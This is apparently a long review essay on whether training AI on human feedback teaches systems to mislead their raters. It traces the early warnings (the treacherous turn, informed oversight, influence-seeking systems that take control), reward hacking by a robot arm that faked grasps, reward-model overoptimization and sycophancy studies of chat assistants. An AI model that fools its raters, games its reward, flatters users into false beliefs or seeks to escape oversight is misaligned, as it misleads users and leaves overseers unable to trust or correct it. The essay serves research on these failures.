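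The optimism is reasonable if the feedback, however rare, is accurate. Suppose an inspector visits one office in 50, the robot can't tell which, and only her verdict counts. A clean office scores 10 and a hidden mess scores 0. Cleaning then averages 0.2 per office and hiding averages 0, so the robot still learns to clean, though more slowly than if she visited every office. But if the inspector never lifts rugs, hiding a mess scores as well as cleaning it and takes less effort, even if she visits all 50 offices. Mistaken feedback is therefore a different problem from rare feedback, because it teaches the robot the wrong thing instead of just slowing its learning. Taylor and colleagues make the same distinction between two research problems: Amodei and colleagues' work on oversight deals mainly with feedback that is hard to get, while informed oversight deals with systems that are "complex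 and potentially deceptive", even when feedback is easy to get.

Amodei and colleagues hedged on timing, writing that "[i]n today's relatively simple systems these problems may not occur", or that developers could correct them without much harm. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and noted that existing systems already exploited glitches in video games. The robot arm that misled its raters a year later is consistent with their hedge, since it was a simple system and its developers fixed the problem by adding white lines. A simple system that never misled anyone would also have been consistent with it, so the arm is weak evidence that Amodei and colleagues predicted the timing well.

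In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues imagine a closer predecessor to the arm, a system trained to put food in a room. A camera and a scale record what is there, and a person presses a button whenever food appears. The system learns to fool all three with a fake sandwich that weighs the right amount and looks real from where the camera and the person are. Nothing in the training data distinguishes this trick from supplying real food.

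OpenAI reported almost exactly this in 2017, including the viewing angle, but with a grasp instead of a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues deserve credit for describing the mechanism, but they didn't predict that a system of that period would use it. They introduce the strategy with "[s]uppose", and they wanted solutions that would still work in systems much more capable than any that existed. They doubted that building ever better sensors would work for such systems. The lines OpenAI added improved the picture in roughly that way, which was enough for a simulated arm.

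Taylor and colleagues also considered how a system might learn to answer questions by trying to convince a second system that a human wrote the answers. If the second system understands grammar but not content, they say, the first will learn only to write grammatical answers. The judge in this example is a machine, and its limits are cruder than a person's, but the example is an early statement of the later worry that training a chat assistant improves only the qualities its judge can assess.

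### The case that human feedback would help

Despite the arm example, many researchers saw training on human judgement as a cure for a problem that looked worse, which was writing goals by hand. If a programmer rewards a robot for using bleach, the robot will waste it, but a person who sees the robot pouring bleach down the drain can disapprove.

The fullest argument for this came in November 2018, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind. They proposed learning the reward from human feedback and then training a system on it. They hoped this would be a "one-stop solution" to a class of failures, including systems that cheat when nobody is watching. If people can recognise a behaviour as bad, the reward model can learn to penalise it, and nobody has to list the bad behaviours in advance.

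Leike and colleagues assume that a system can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". For example, most people can tell whether a backflip looks right, though few can perform one. Where the second assumption holds, a person can train a system to do things she couldn't do herself, and the system should find it difficult to mislead her.

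They also give a short proof that a suitable reward exists. If the system behaves as it should in at least one possible history, one can define a reward given only for such histories, and a system that maximises it will behave well. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that raters can teach this reward. Raters who can't tell an honest history from a fake one, like those who judged the arm, can't teach it.

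The assumption about evaluation compares the difficulty of judging an outcome with that of producing a good one. But a system can mislead raters without producing a good outcome, so the relevant comparison for rater manipulation is between judging an outcome and faking it. The two comparisons can give different answers for the same task. For a robot arm, judging a grasp is easier than performing one, but faking one by hovering in front of the camera is easier still.

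Leike and colleagues discuss an exception that bears on language models. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as finding it, because the judge has little to evaluate. They reply that the user can ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This is probably the most testable claim in the paper. If it is right, raters should reject wrong answers more reliably when a system has to explain them. If systems learn to write convincing explanations for wrong answers, asking for an explanation could lead raters to accept more of them.

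"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) says that success isn't guaranteed and that the document shouldn't be read as a plan that will achieve alignment. For domains too complex for people to judge unaided, it proposes that systems trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next system. Christiano had a similar scheme, in which a person oversees an AI with help from several copies of the current version.

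These schemes explain why some researchers thought an overseer only slightly more able than the system would suffice. If each new system is a little less capable than the person and assistants who judge it, the judges never fall behind. Supporters usually added the condition that the system mustn't have relevant information the overseer lacks. Their hope therefore depended on solving the informed oversight problem, which Christiano had described in 2016 and which isn't solved by having a rater look at two clips for a few seconds.

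### Warnings and remedies after the arm

In May 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to make the human judge's job easier in *AI safety via debate*. They accepted that asking people to judge a system's behaviour directly can fail when the task is too complicated. In their scheme, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Their central hypothesis was that exposing a lie is easier than sustaining one. If so, a system that misleads the judge will lose to an opponent that points out the flaw.

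"AI safety via debate" (2018) reports a small test in which an image classifier replaced the human judge. The classifier saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This result is encouraging about the structure of the game, but it is little evidence about human judges, because an image classifier doesn't get tired or fall for rhetoric.

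*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Irving and Amanda Askell published in February 2019, addressed that gap. Methods that learn from people depend on how people reason, including their biases and the limits of what they know, so a scheme that works with an ideal judge may fail with a real one. Since language models weren't yet good enough to debate in ordinary English, Irving and Askell suggested experiments in which people would play the debaters as well as the judge. They treated the quality of human judgement as something to measure, and so didn't predict in which direction judges would err, or by how much. This was sensible given how little anyone had measured.

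A month later, Christiano published *What failure looks like*, a much darker essay that tells two stories. In the part headed "You get what you measure", machine learning makes people far better at pursuing whatever they can easily measure. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find the truth, and a drop in reported crime is easier to measure than a drop in crime. People correct the worst failures for a while, but the measures gradually stop tracking what anyone wanted and society loses the ability to notice, even if no system plans to deceive.

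In the other story, training by trial and error happens to produce systems that seek influence. They perform well in training because doing so gets them more influence, and they stop cooperating when a crisis gives them the chance. This is close to the treacherous turn, except that the goal comes from training rather than from a mistaken programmer. Christiano later told Filan, on AXRP (2021), that this is worse than ordinary misconduct because human employees might embezzle some money, while these systems might have "grabbed the machinery by which you could have chosen to delegate to someone else".

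Both stories imply very large harm, but neither includes an estimate of how often a feedback-trained system would mislead a rater or how much of that the training would cause. The essay also has no timeline. It appeared a few months before researchers published the first experiments that trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences.

### The disagreement about onset

Some forecasters expected only capable planners to mislead their raters, while others expected it from simple systems. They differed about how a misleading output would be found. In the treacherous turn, the system finds it by considering what its developers believe, comparing ways to influence them and picking one. In the informed oversight argument, training can do the whole search. The system tries many variations, and the ones that are rated highly become habits, even if the system never thinks about its raters.

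Christiano hoped in 2016 that a judge with access to the system's reasoning could catch an attack by watching the system plan it. That might work if the system plans its attacks. But if training has reinforced a habit that happens to exploit the judge's blind spot, the reasoning may be about something else and contain nothing suspicious. Training changes a system gradually, so a judge who checks often might notice the habit forming and reverse it, but only if she recognised it as a fault. The arm's raters couldn't do that because the picture gave them no sense of depth.

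The two expectations also require different evidence. Simple systems that fool raters support the view that systems will mislead wherever faking good work is easier than judging it. They provide almost no evidence for the treacherous turn, which requires showing that a system tracks its overseers and behaves differently because of what it expects them to do. A lack of planning in early chatbots does not refute Bostrom either, because he was writing about much stronger systems. The two views are compatible, and Christiano held both in 2019, expecting simple exploitation first and planned deception later.

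The expectation about simple systems also has a weakness, because some aspect of almost every task is hard to judge, so a supporter could explain nearly any failure after the fact. It is a proper forecast only if it predicts that feedback training will make systems mislead raters more on tasks where wrong outputs are hard to check, and little or no more where checking is easy. The early warnings implied this difference, but none specified how large it should be.

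The table sets out each text's claims. "Before" and "after" refer to OpenAI's announcement of the arm.

| Text | Date | Direction | Size | Onset | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014, before | More, following a period of apparent safety | None given | No year; once the system can resist its developers | The system's goals conflict with theirs and it can plan around them |
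| Christiano on approval-directed agents (Arbital) | By 2015, before | Less concealment than with a fixed goal, but some exploitation of rating errors | None given; expects people to notice mistakes quickly | No year | The overseer misunderstands an action |
| Christiano on informed oversight and reward engineering | Spring 2016, before | More | None given | No year; possible even when the system is less able than the judge | The system has information about its output that the judge lacks |
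| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016, before | More as systems grow more complex | None given | No year; perhaps not in the simple systems of 2016 | A cheap sign of approval replaces a thorough inspection |
| Taylor and colleagues | 2016, before | More | None given | No year; mainly concerned with much more capable systems | Faking is easier than detecting, or the system knows its programmers would change its goals |
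| Irving, Christiano and Amodei on debate | May 2018, after | More under direct judgement of hard tasks, less under debate | None given | No year | The task is too complicated for a person to judge directly |
| Leike and colleagues | November 2018, after | Less, if their assumptions hold | None given | No year | Judging an outcome is easier than producing a good one |
| Irving and Askell | February 2019, after | Left open | None given | No year | Depends on how well real people judge |
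| Christiano, *What failure looks like* | March 2019, after | More | No rate given; very large harm to society | No year; gradual at first, with a possible sudden break later | People optimise what is easy to measure, or training produces systems that seek influence |

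## The first language models trained on feedback, 2019 to 2022

Feedback training reached language models six months after Christiano's *What failure looks like*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The team included Christiano, Irving and Dario Amodei, so some of the people who had given the warnings were well placed to notice if those warnings came true.

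### Summarisers that learned to copy

Training worked well for style. Raters picked the happiest of four continuations of a passage from a book, and after training on 5,000 of these choices, the model wrote continuations that raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. Summarization took far more feedback, up to 60,000 choices. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones suspiciously often, for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

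Ziegler and colleagues found that their models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. They called the models "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. The Reddit model began its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time if the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". Feedback may not have taught it to skip greetings, since the original model skipped them too. Raters slightly preferred a much cruder method, copying the first three sentences of every text.

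The researchers offered two explanations. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate, so training reinforced copying. Copying is also easy to check for, so a rater who mainly looked for copied text could work quickly. New samples went to raters throughout training, which made quality control harder, and the team did not notice that raters were using this shortcut.

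The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each system for claims that the source didn't support:

| System | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before any of this training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on feedback | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries, then feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

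Feedback training alone made GPT-2's summaries far more accurate. When GPT-2 had first been trained on human-written summaries, feedback training increased the number of accurate summaries by three in one comparison and by one in the other, which could easily be chance.

This makes it hard to call the copying manipulation of the raters, because manipulation requires a false belief. Raters could see both the source and the summary, and copying was a sign of accuracy. The most plausible false belief is that the copied summaries were better than the human-written ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that even this may have been true for news. Its raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and when the researchers checked by hand, they generally agreed with the raters.

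The 2019 Reddit result is probably the first case in which feedback training taught a language model to exploit raters' shortcuts. Raters preferred a post's first three sentences to its author's own summary 97% of the time. In 2020, when the researchers trained raters more carefully, simple copying did poorly on Reddit. The two projects filtered the posts differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 2019 raters were relying on a shortcut. The 2019 result is at most a weak case of misled raters, because they mainly overrated dull summaries that were mostly true.

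Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who trained it, since training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they work. Two of the researchers agreed on the best of four samples about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a hired rater agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Much of what the reward model learned therefore differed from the researchers' idea of quality.

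### Summaries that got worse under harder training

To fix the rating process, Stiennon and colleagues collected judgements in large batches, gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with researchers. When comparing two summaries, where guessing would give 50% agreement, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73%.

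Feedback training then produced summaries that people liked for better reasons. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. They also rated summaries from feedback-trained models as more accurate. These models had learned to write longer summaries, which explained some of the preference, but most of it remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

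The researchers also tested what happens when a policy is trained too hard against its reward model. Feedback training normally penalizes a policy for drifting from the starting model, so they trained several policies with penalties of different strengths and had raters compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. With light training, the summaries improved. With harder training, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Many of the summaries from a heavily trained policy ended with a rude plea for help, in phrases such as "pls halp".

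In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this decline scales. Human raters would have had to make a huge number of judgements, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then trained policies to raise the smaller models' scores and compared those scores with the gold scores the policies were supposed to raise.

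They measured the amount of training by d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL). The simplest method they tested is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For this method, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model eat into it. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For best-of-n sampling, KL is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out the effect of choosing from more answers. The table uses invented values, with α set to 1:

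| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score, weaker reward model (β = 0.25) | Gold score, stronger reward model (β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

When the weaker reward model picks the best of several answers, quality peaks at about 150 answers and then falls, even though the scores of the chosen answers keep rising. The stronger reward model still improves quality at 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions at 60,000.

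For reinforcement learning, the gold score fits the formula R(d) = d(α − β ln d). It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is about 2.7 times as large. In both cases, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of data, which depends on how much human judgement developers collect.

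Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance and had almost the same gap between predicted and actual scores. This counts slightly against the idea that more capable systems are automatically better at gaming their reward. But the study compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model actively. They warned that their laws might not hold for models that could.

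### Why fooling the reward model differs from fooling a person

Stiennon and colleagues' result is evidence against the claim, which these experiments are sometimes said to confirm, that feedback training teaches models to deceive people. The raters themselves noticed the decline, and they didn't need an expert to see that a summary ending in "pls halp" was bad. If training had taught the model to mislead raters, their approval would have kept rising as the summaries got worse.

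Each possibility would show up differently in the three quantities that Wen and colleagues distinguish:

| What training has done | Reward model's score | Raters' approval | Quality on a careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the answers | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Exploited the reward model | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Misled the raters | Rises | Rises | Falls or stays flat |

The 2022 experiment used the gold model in place of both the raters and the careful check, so it could not measure a gap between the two. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and mention OpenAI's grasping arm as a case their set-up couldn't capture.

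*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers newer methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them well. But it has the same limitation, because it used GPT-4's judgements in place of true quality and so doesn't show whether people would have been misled.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate that splitting training into k rounds, and retraining the reward model on fresh feedback before each one, would raise the final gold score by βd ln(k), or about 1.39βd for four rounds. As with the similar advice from 2017, fresh feedback helps only with errors in the reward model.

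### InstructGPT and fewer invented facts

The best evidence against the warnings came from InstructGPT, a family of assistants that OpenAI built from GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' outputs. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

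If InstructGPT had won this approval by misleading its raters, we might expect it to invent more facts. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, it made up information at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, though the size of that improvement is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but describe the gains in their results as "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

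These results count against the simple claim that training on approval makes models less truthful. They are weaker evidence about the effect of feedback, because InstructGPT had first learned from example answers. Those examples could explain the whole improvement, and feedback might have undone some of it.

The raters who counted the invented facts could also have missed some. If they missed 10% of GPT-3's, its true rate would be about 46%, and InstructGPT's true rate could be as high only if they missed more than half of its invented facts. That seems unlikely, because the raters could check the source text. But that also makes these tasks a poor test of the warnings, which were mostly about work that raters can't easily check.

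Some of InstructGPT's faults look like habits that raters rewarded. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result and listed the factors involved. This answer looks careful but is less useful than saying that the pumpkin will break. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

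InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that "[s]ome experts believe" the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. GPT-3 answered the same question with nonsense about the flavour of enlightenment. Both answers accept the premise, but InstructGPT's sounds more like something a person might believe. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate faults, so they don't show how common the faults were. The researchers attributed InstructGPT's acceptance of false premises to a lack of such questions in the training data rather than to raters rewarding agreement.

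### WebGPT and the choice of sources

WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system, gave raters more help with checking answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer that cited them, so raters could judge whether the quotations supported the answer without researching the subject themselves. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answers to those written by people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, 75% of that model's answers were true, and every WebGPT model was more truthful than every GPT-3 model tested.

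But the quotations also created a new way to mislead raters. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even if those references misrepresent the evidence overall. Raters see the quotations in the answer but not the pages the system read and left out. If one-sided quotations make an answer look better supported, raters will tend to prefer it.

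WebGPT's best version wrote 64 answers to each question and used the one its reward model scored highest. If the reward model had learned that raters like answers that cite one-sided evidence, selection alone would favour any such answers among the 64.

Nakano and colleagues reported "early signs" that WebGPT chose sources to convince its raters, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. Their evidence was that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question and seemed to be influenced by the question's stance. This is suggestive, but GPT-3 may already have had the same tendency, and accepting a question's assumptions isn't the same as choosing sources to convince a rater. The researchers didn't measure how often WebGPT left out contrary evidence, or whether it did so more after training on feedback.

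The WebGPT paper had better evidence for its concern that people might rely on the model too much. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations made it look more authoritative. Asked whether wishing for something in a dream makes it come true, it answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". A system that makes fewer errors can still mislead people more often if they believe a larger share of those errors. For example, if errors fall from 40 to 25 in 100 answers but the share people believe rises from 30% to 60%, the number of believed errors rises from 12 to 15.

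WebGPT also shows why nobody had measured this. Nakano and colleagues thought their system made up fewer facts than GPT-3, but they didn't test that belief directly because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

### The first large test of sycophancy

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which tested whether models tell people what they want to hear. They used a language model to write many of the test questions, which let them test for a wide range of behaviours.

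In the sycophancy test, an invented user gave an introduction that revealed their views, for instance as a political conservative or liberal. The user then asked a multiple-choice question about a disputed matter in politics, philosophy or AI research. The researchers counted how often the model chose the answer this user would favour. If a question had two options and equal numbers of users favoured each, a model that ignored the introduction would match the user half the time.

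Larger models matched the user's view more often than smaller ones. Large models agreed with users about equally often whether they had gone through a lot of feedback training, a little or none. Perez and colleagues concluded that this training doesn't remove sycophancy, and said it may encourage models to keep it.

This result matched neither the warnings, which implied that training on approval would make models agree with people more, nor the hope among supporters of feedback that raters would penalise flattery. The models had apparently learned to agree with people from their original training text, perhaps because people in online discussions often talk to others who share their views.

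This doesn't prove that feedback training has no effect on sycophancy, for two reasons. First, a model that already agrees most of the time has little room to agree more. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, a one-point reward for agreement would raise a model's rate of agreement from 90% to only 96%. Second, the test used questions on which people reasonably disagree. Agreeing with a liberal about the size of government doesn't give anyone a false belief, so the test measured how often the model matched people's opinions, not whether it would endorse their errors.

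In 2023, a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist ran the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy at any size, so the earlier finding about base models was not general. The difference could come from the different text the two companies used for training, or from how the prompt presented the conversation, which can strongly affect a base model's answers. The result reopened the question of how much sycophancy feedback training adds, because a model that starts with little could acquire much more. Later studies took up that question.

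### What an observer could fairly have said at the end of 2022

An observer in December 2022 wouldn't have known about the rerun. The fairest verdict then was that the forecast's direction remained unproven for language models. The closest thing to a direct test had found no change in sycophancy, and the assistants built with feedback invented fewer facts than the models they came from. No one had shown that feedback training made raters accept more wrong answers, because the false positive rate hadn't been measured in the same model before and after training.

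The evidence from this period did not show that the warnings had failed. They applied most clearly to tasks where faking good work is easier than checking it, and researchers had mostly tested summaries and short answers that raters could compare with a source. The 2019 copying showed that a language model could learn from raters' shortcuts, but it stopped being a serious problem once researchers supervised the raters more closely. This supports the mechanism behind the warnings and also suggests that ordinary care could limit the damage.

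At the end of 2022, the earliest known case of a language model exploiting shortcuts its raters took was from 2019, two years after a simulated robot arm had fooled its raters. No one had yet measured a language model learning through feedback to persuade raters of something false. Nor had anyone documented an effect on users, although OpenAI's customers had been using InstructGPT models for months and ChatGPT had been public for a few weeks.

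## Sycophancy in chat assistants and how much of it feedback training causes, 2023 to 2026

The large sycophancy test of 2022 used invented users and multiple-choice questions about opinions. It did not show whether the assistants people were using would endorse something false because the user believed it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reported the first broad test of this. It covered five assistants trained on human feedback: Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta.

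### Five assistants and four tests

The researchers changed what the user appeared to think and checked whether the answer changed with it:

- *Feedback.* The user asks for comments on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, and adds that they like it or dislike it.
- *Challenge.* The assistant answers a factual question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- *Suggestion.* The user asks a question and offers a wrong answer, while admitting to being "really not sure".
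- *Mimicry.* The user asks for an analysis of a famous poem but names the wrong poet. The assistants could all name the right poet when asked directly.

The assistants praised the same text more when the user said they liked it, and often went along when the user credited a poem to the wrong poet. When the user challenged an answer, GPT-4 changed it on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and the pattern was much the same when they had claimed to be at least 95% confident. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

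These results established that sycophancy was common in real products. They give little evidence of whether feedback training raised or lowered it, because Sharma and colleagues ran the four tests on finished assistants, not on the models they were built from. They also don't show how many people would have been misled, because an assistant that abandons a correct answer has failed even if the user doesn't believe the new one. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers weren't testing how people perceive the answers.

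### What raters and reward models preferred

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the feedback. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of choices by Anthropic's raters. The labels covered 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model used these labels to predict the raters' choices. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

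Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning. No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

The effect of a six-point bias on a trained model depends on the strength of the training. A 56% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If a model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, training at a strength of 1 in the formula from the first section would raise that to 24%, and a strength of 10 would raise it to 74%. The preference for truth would lower both figures, so neither is a prediction. But they show why we can't infer the size of an assistant's bias from a mild bias in its raters.

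The researchers also tested raters directly, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they chose a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception from 4,096 attempts by a model. They compared it with a brief correction and with a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

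The 95% figure may reflect the reward model's preference for detail as much as for agreement, because the brief correction gave no reasons. The sycophantic answer had also been selected from thousands. The 45% figure is a fairer comparison, though it covers only the hardest cases. Human raters, working without internet access, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. This fits well with the early warnings of trouble where answers are difficult to check. The raters weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no personal stake in being agreed with.

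Optimising answers against this reward model had mixed effects. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant became less likely to accept a wrong suggestion or repeat a wrong attribution. But biased praise and mimicry increased during the reinforcement-learning stage of Claude 2. For those two behaviours, this before-and-after comparison in a commercial assistant supports the early warnings about the direction of change. The model was already sycophantic when the stage began, though, so its earlier training probably contributed too.

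### When training on a reward amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when feedback training should make sycophancy worse. Their argument goes from the trained model back to the raters:

1. A user's message reveals a false belief. Before feedback training, the model agrees with it in a share p of its answers and corrects it in the rest.
2. Ideal training against a reward r multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The number β is the strength of training.
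3. Let M₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers and M₀ the average over the corrections. After training, the share of agreeing answers is pM₁ / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀).
4. If the model starts with some answers of each kind, this share is larger than p exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. In other words, agreement must be over-represented among the answers to which the reward gives most weight.
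5. When training is light, the condition reduces to a comparison of averages. Agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.
6. That gap in reward comes from comparisons in which a rater sees one answer of each kind. Take the log-odds that the rater picks the agreeing answer, and average them over all such pairs. If the preference formula fits the raters' choices exactly, a positive average produces a positive gap.

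The reward can favour correction on average even when raters pick agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so grovelling that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the heavy losses pull its average log-odds of winning down to −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

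The strength of training can also determine whether it increases or reduces flattery, so a forecast that more training on approval always means more flattery is wrong even in theory. Suppose a model agrees half the time. Every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the remaining correction scores 5, so corrections average only 0.5. With weak training (β = 0.2), the model's agreement rate rises to 51%. With stronger training (β = 1), it falls to 15% because the rare high-scoring corrections become much more likely.

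The argument also explains how sycophancy can increase, but not how it starts. If the model never agrees with a false belief, p is zero and training on the reward has no such agreement to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues. For each question, they generated 64 answers with the model told to agree with the user's mistake and 64 with it told to correct the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

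Most prompts therefore favoured correction, and the net effect depends on how strong the preference is in each direction. The selection test mainly confirms the arithmetic, because a reward model that prefers agreement will select it. Their comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning is a better test of whether training raises or lowers sycophancy, and the later version was more sycophantic. They didn't trace the effect all the way from human raters to a trained assistant, and the reward models may have picked up their preferences in other ways.

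Shapira and colleagues also left open why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find a supportive answer pleasant even when they know it is wrong, or they may share the user's misconception. In the second case, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers.

### Gap, push and flip

Finding the source of sycophancy requires testing a model at each stage of its training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints come from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3 (which starts from the Llama-3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

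OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 have checkpoints between the stages of post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches a model to imitate example answers, so it isn't feedback training. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) comes next and trains the model on feedback, given as pairs of answers marked as better and worse, without a separate reward model.

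Yao and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B". Earlier studies had mostly counted how often a model changed its answer. That count mixes up how strongly the suggestion influenced the model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with, so the researchers separated them:

- The *gap* is the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one, before it sees the suggestion. It equals ln(probability of own answer / probability of suggested answer).
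- The *push* is how much of that lead the suggestion removes.
- A *flip* happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the gap.

Here are two invented models that both know the right answer and then see a user suggest a wrong one:

| Invented model | Odds of right answer over suggested one, before | Gap | Odds after the suggestion | Push | Flip? |
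|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 to 1 (60% against 20%) | 1.10 | 1 to 2 | 1.79 | Yes |
| Post-trained model | 196 to 1 (98% against 0.5%) | 5.28 | 9.8 to 1 | 3.00 | No |

The user's suggestion cut the base model's odds by a factor of 6 and the post-trained model's by a factor of 20. So the user influenced the post-trained model more, even though it looks immune to pressure when judged by how often its answer flipped.

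Post-training widened the lead of the models' preferred answers by a factor of about 2 to 20, but raised accuracy by only a few percentage points on most datasets. When the user's suggestion came with the question, the firmer models flipped less often than their base models, but the suggestion shifted their preferences at least as much. Their firmness would also make them less likely to accept a helpful correction when they were wrong, so a low flip rate isn't necessarily good.

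### Two behaviours with different origins

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and generally deferred more when the source was more credible. A professor's claim moved the models more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between each base model and its released descendants on each dataset. The order of the sources stayed the same in 196 of 200 cases.

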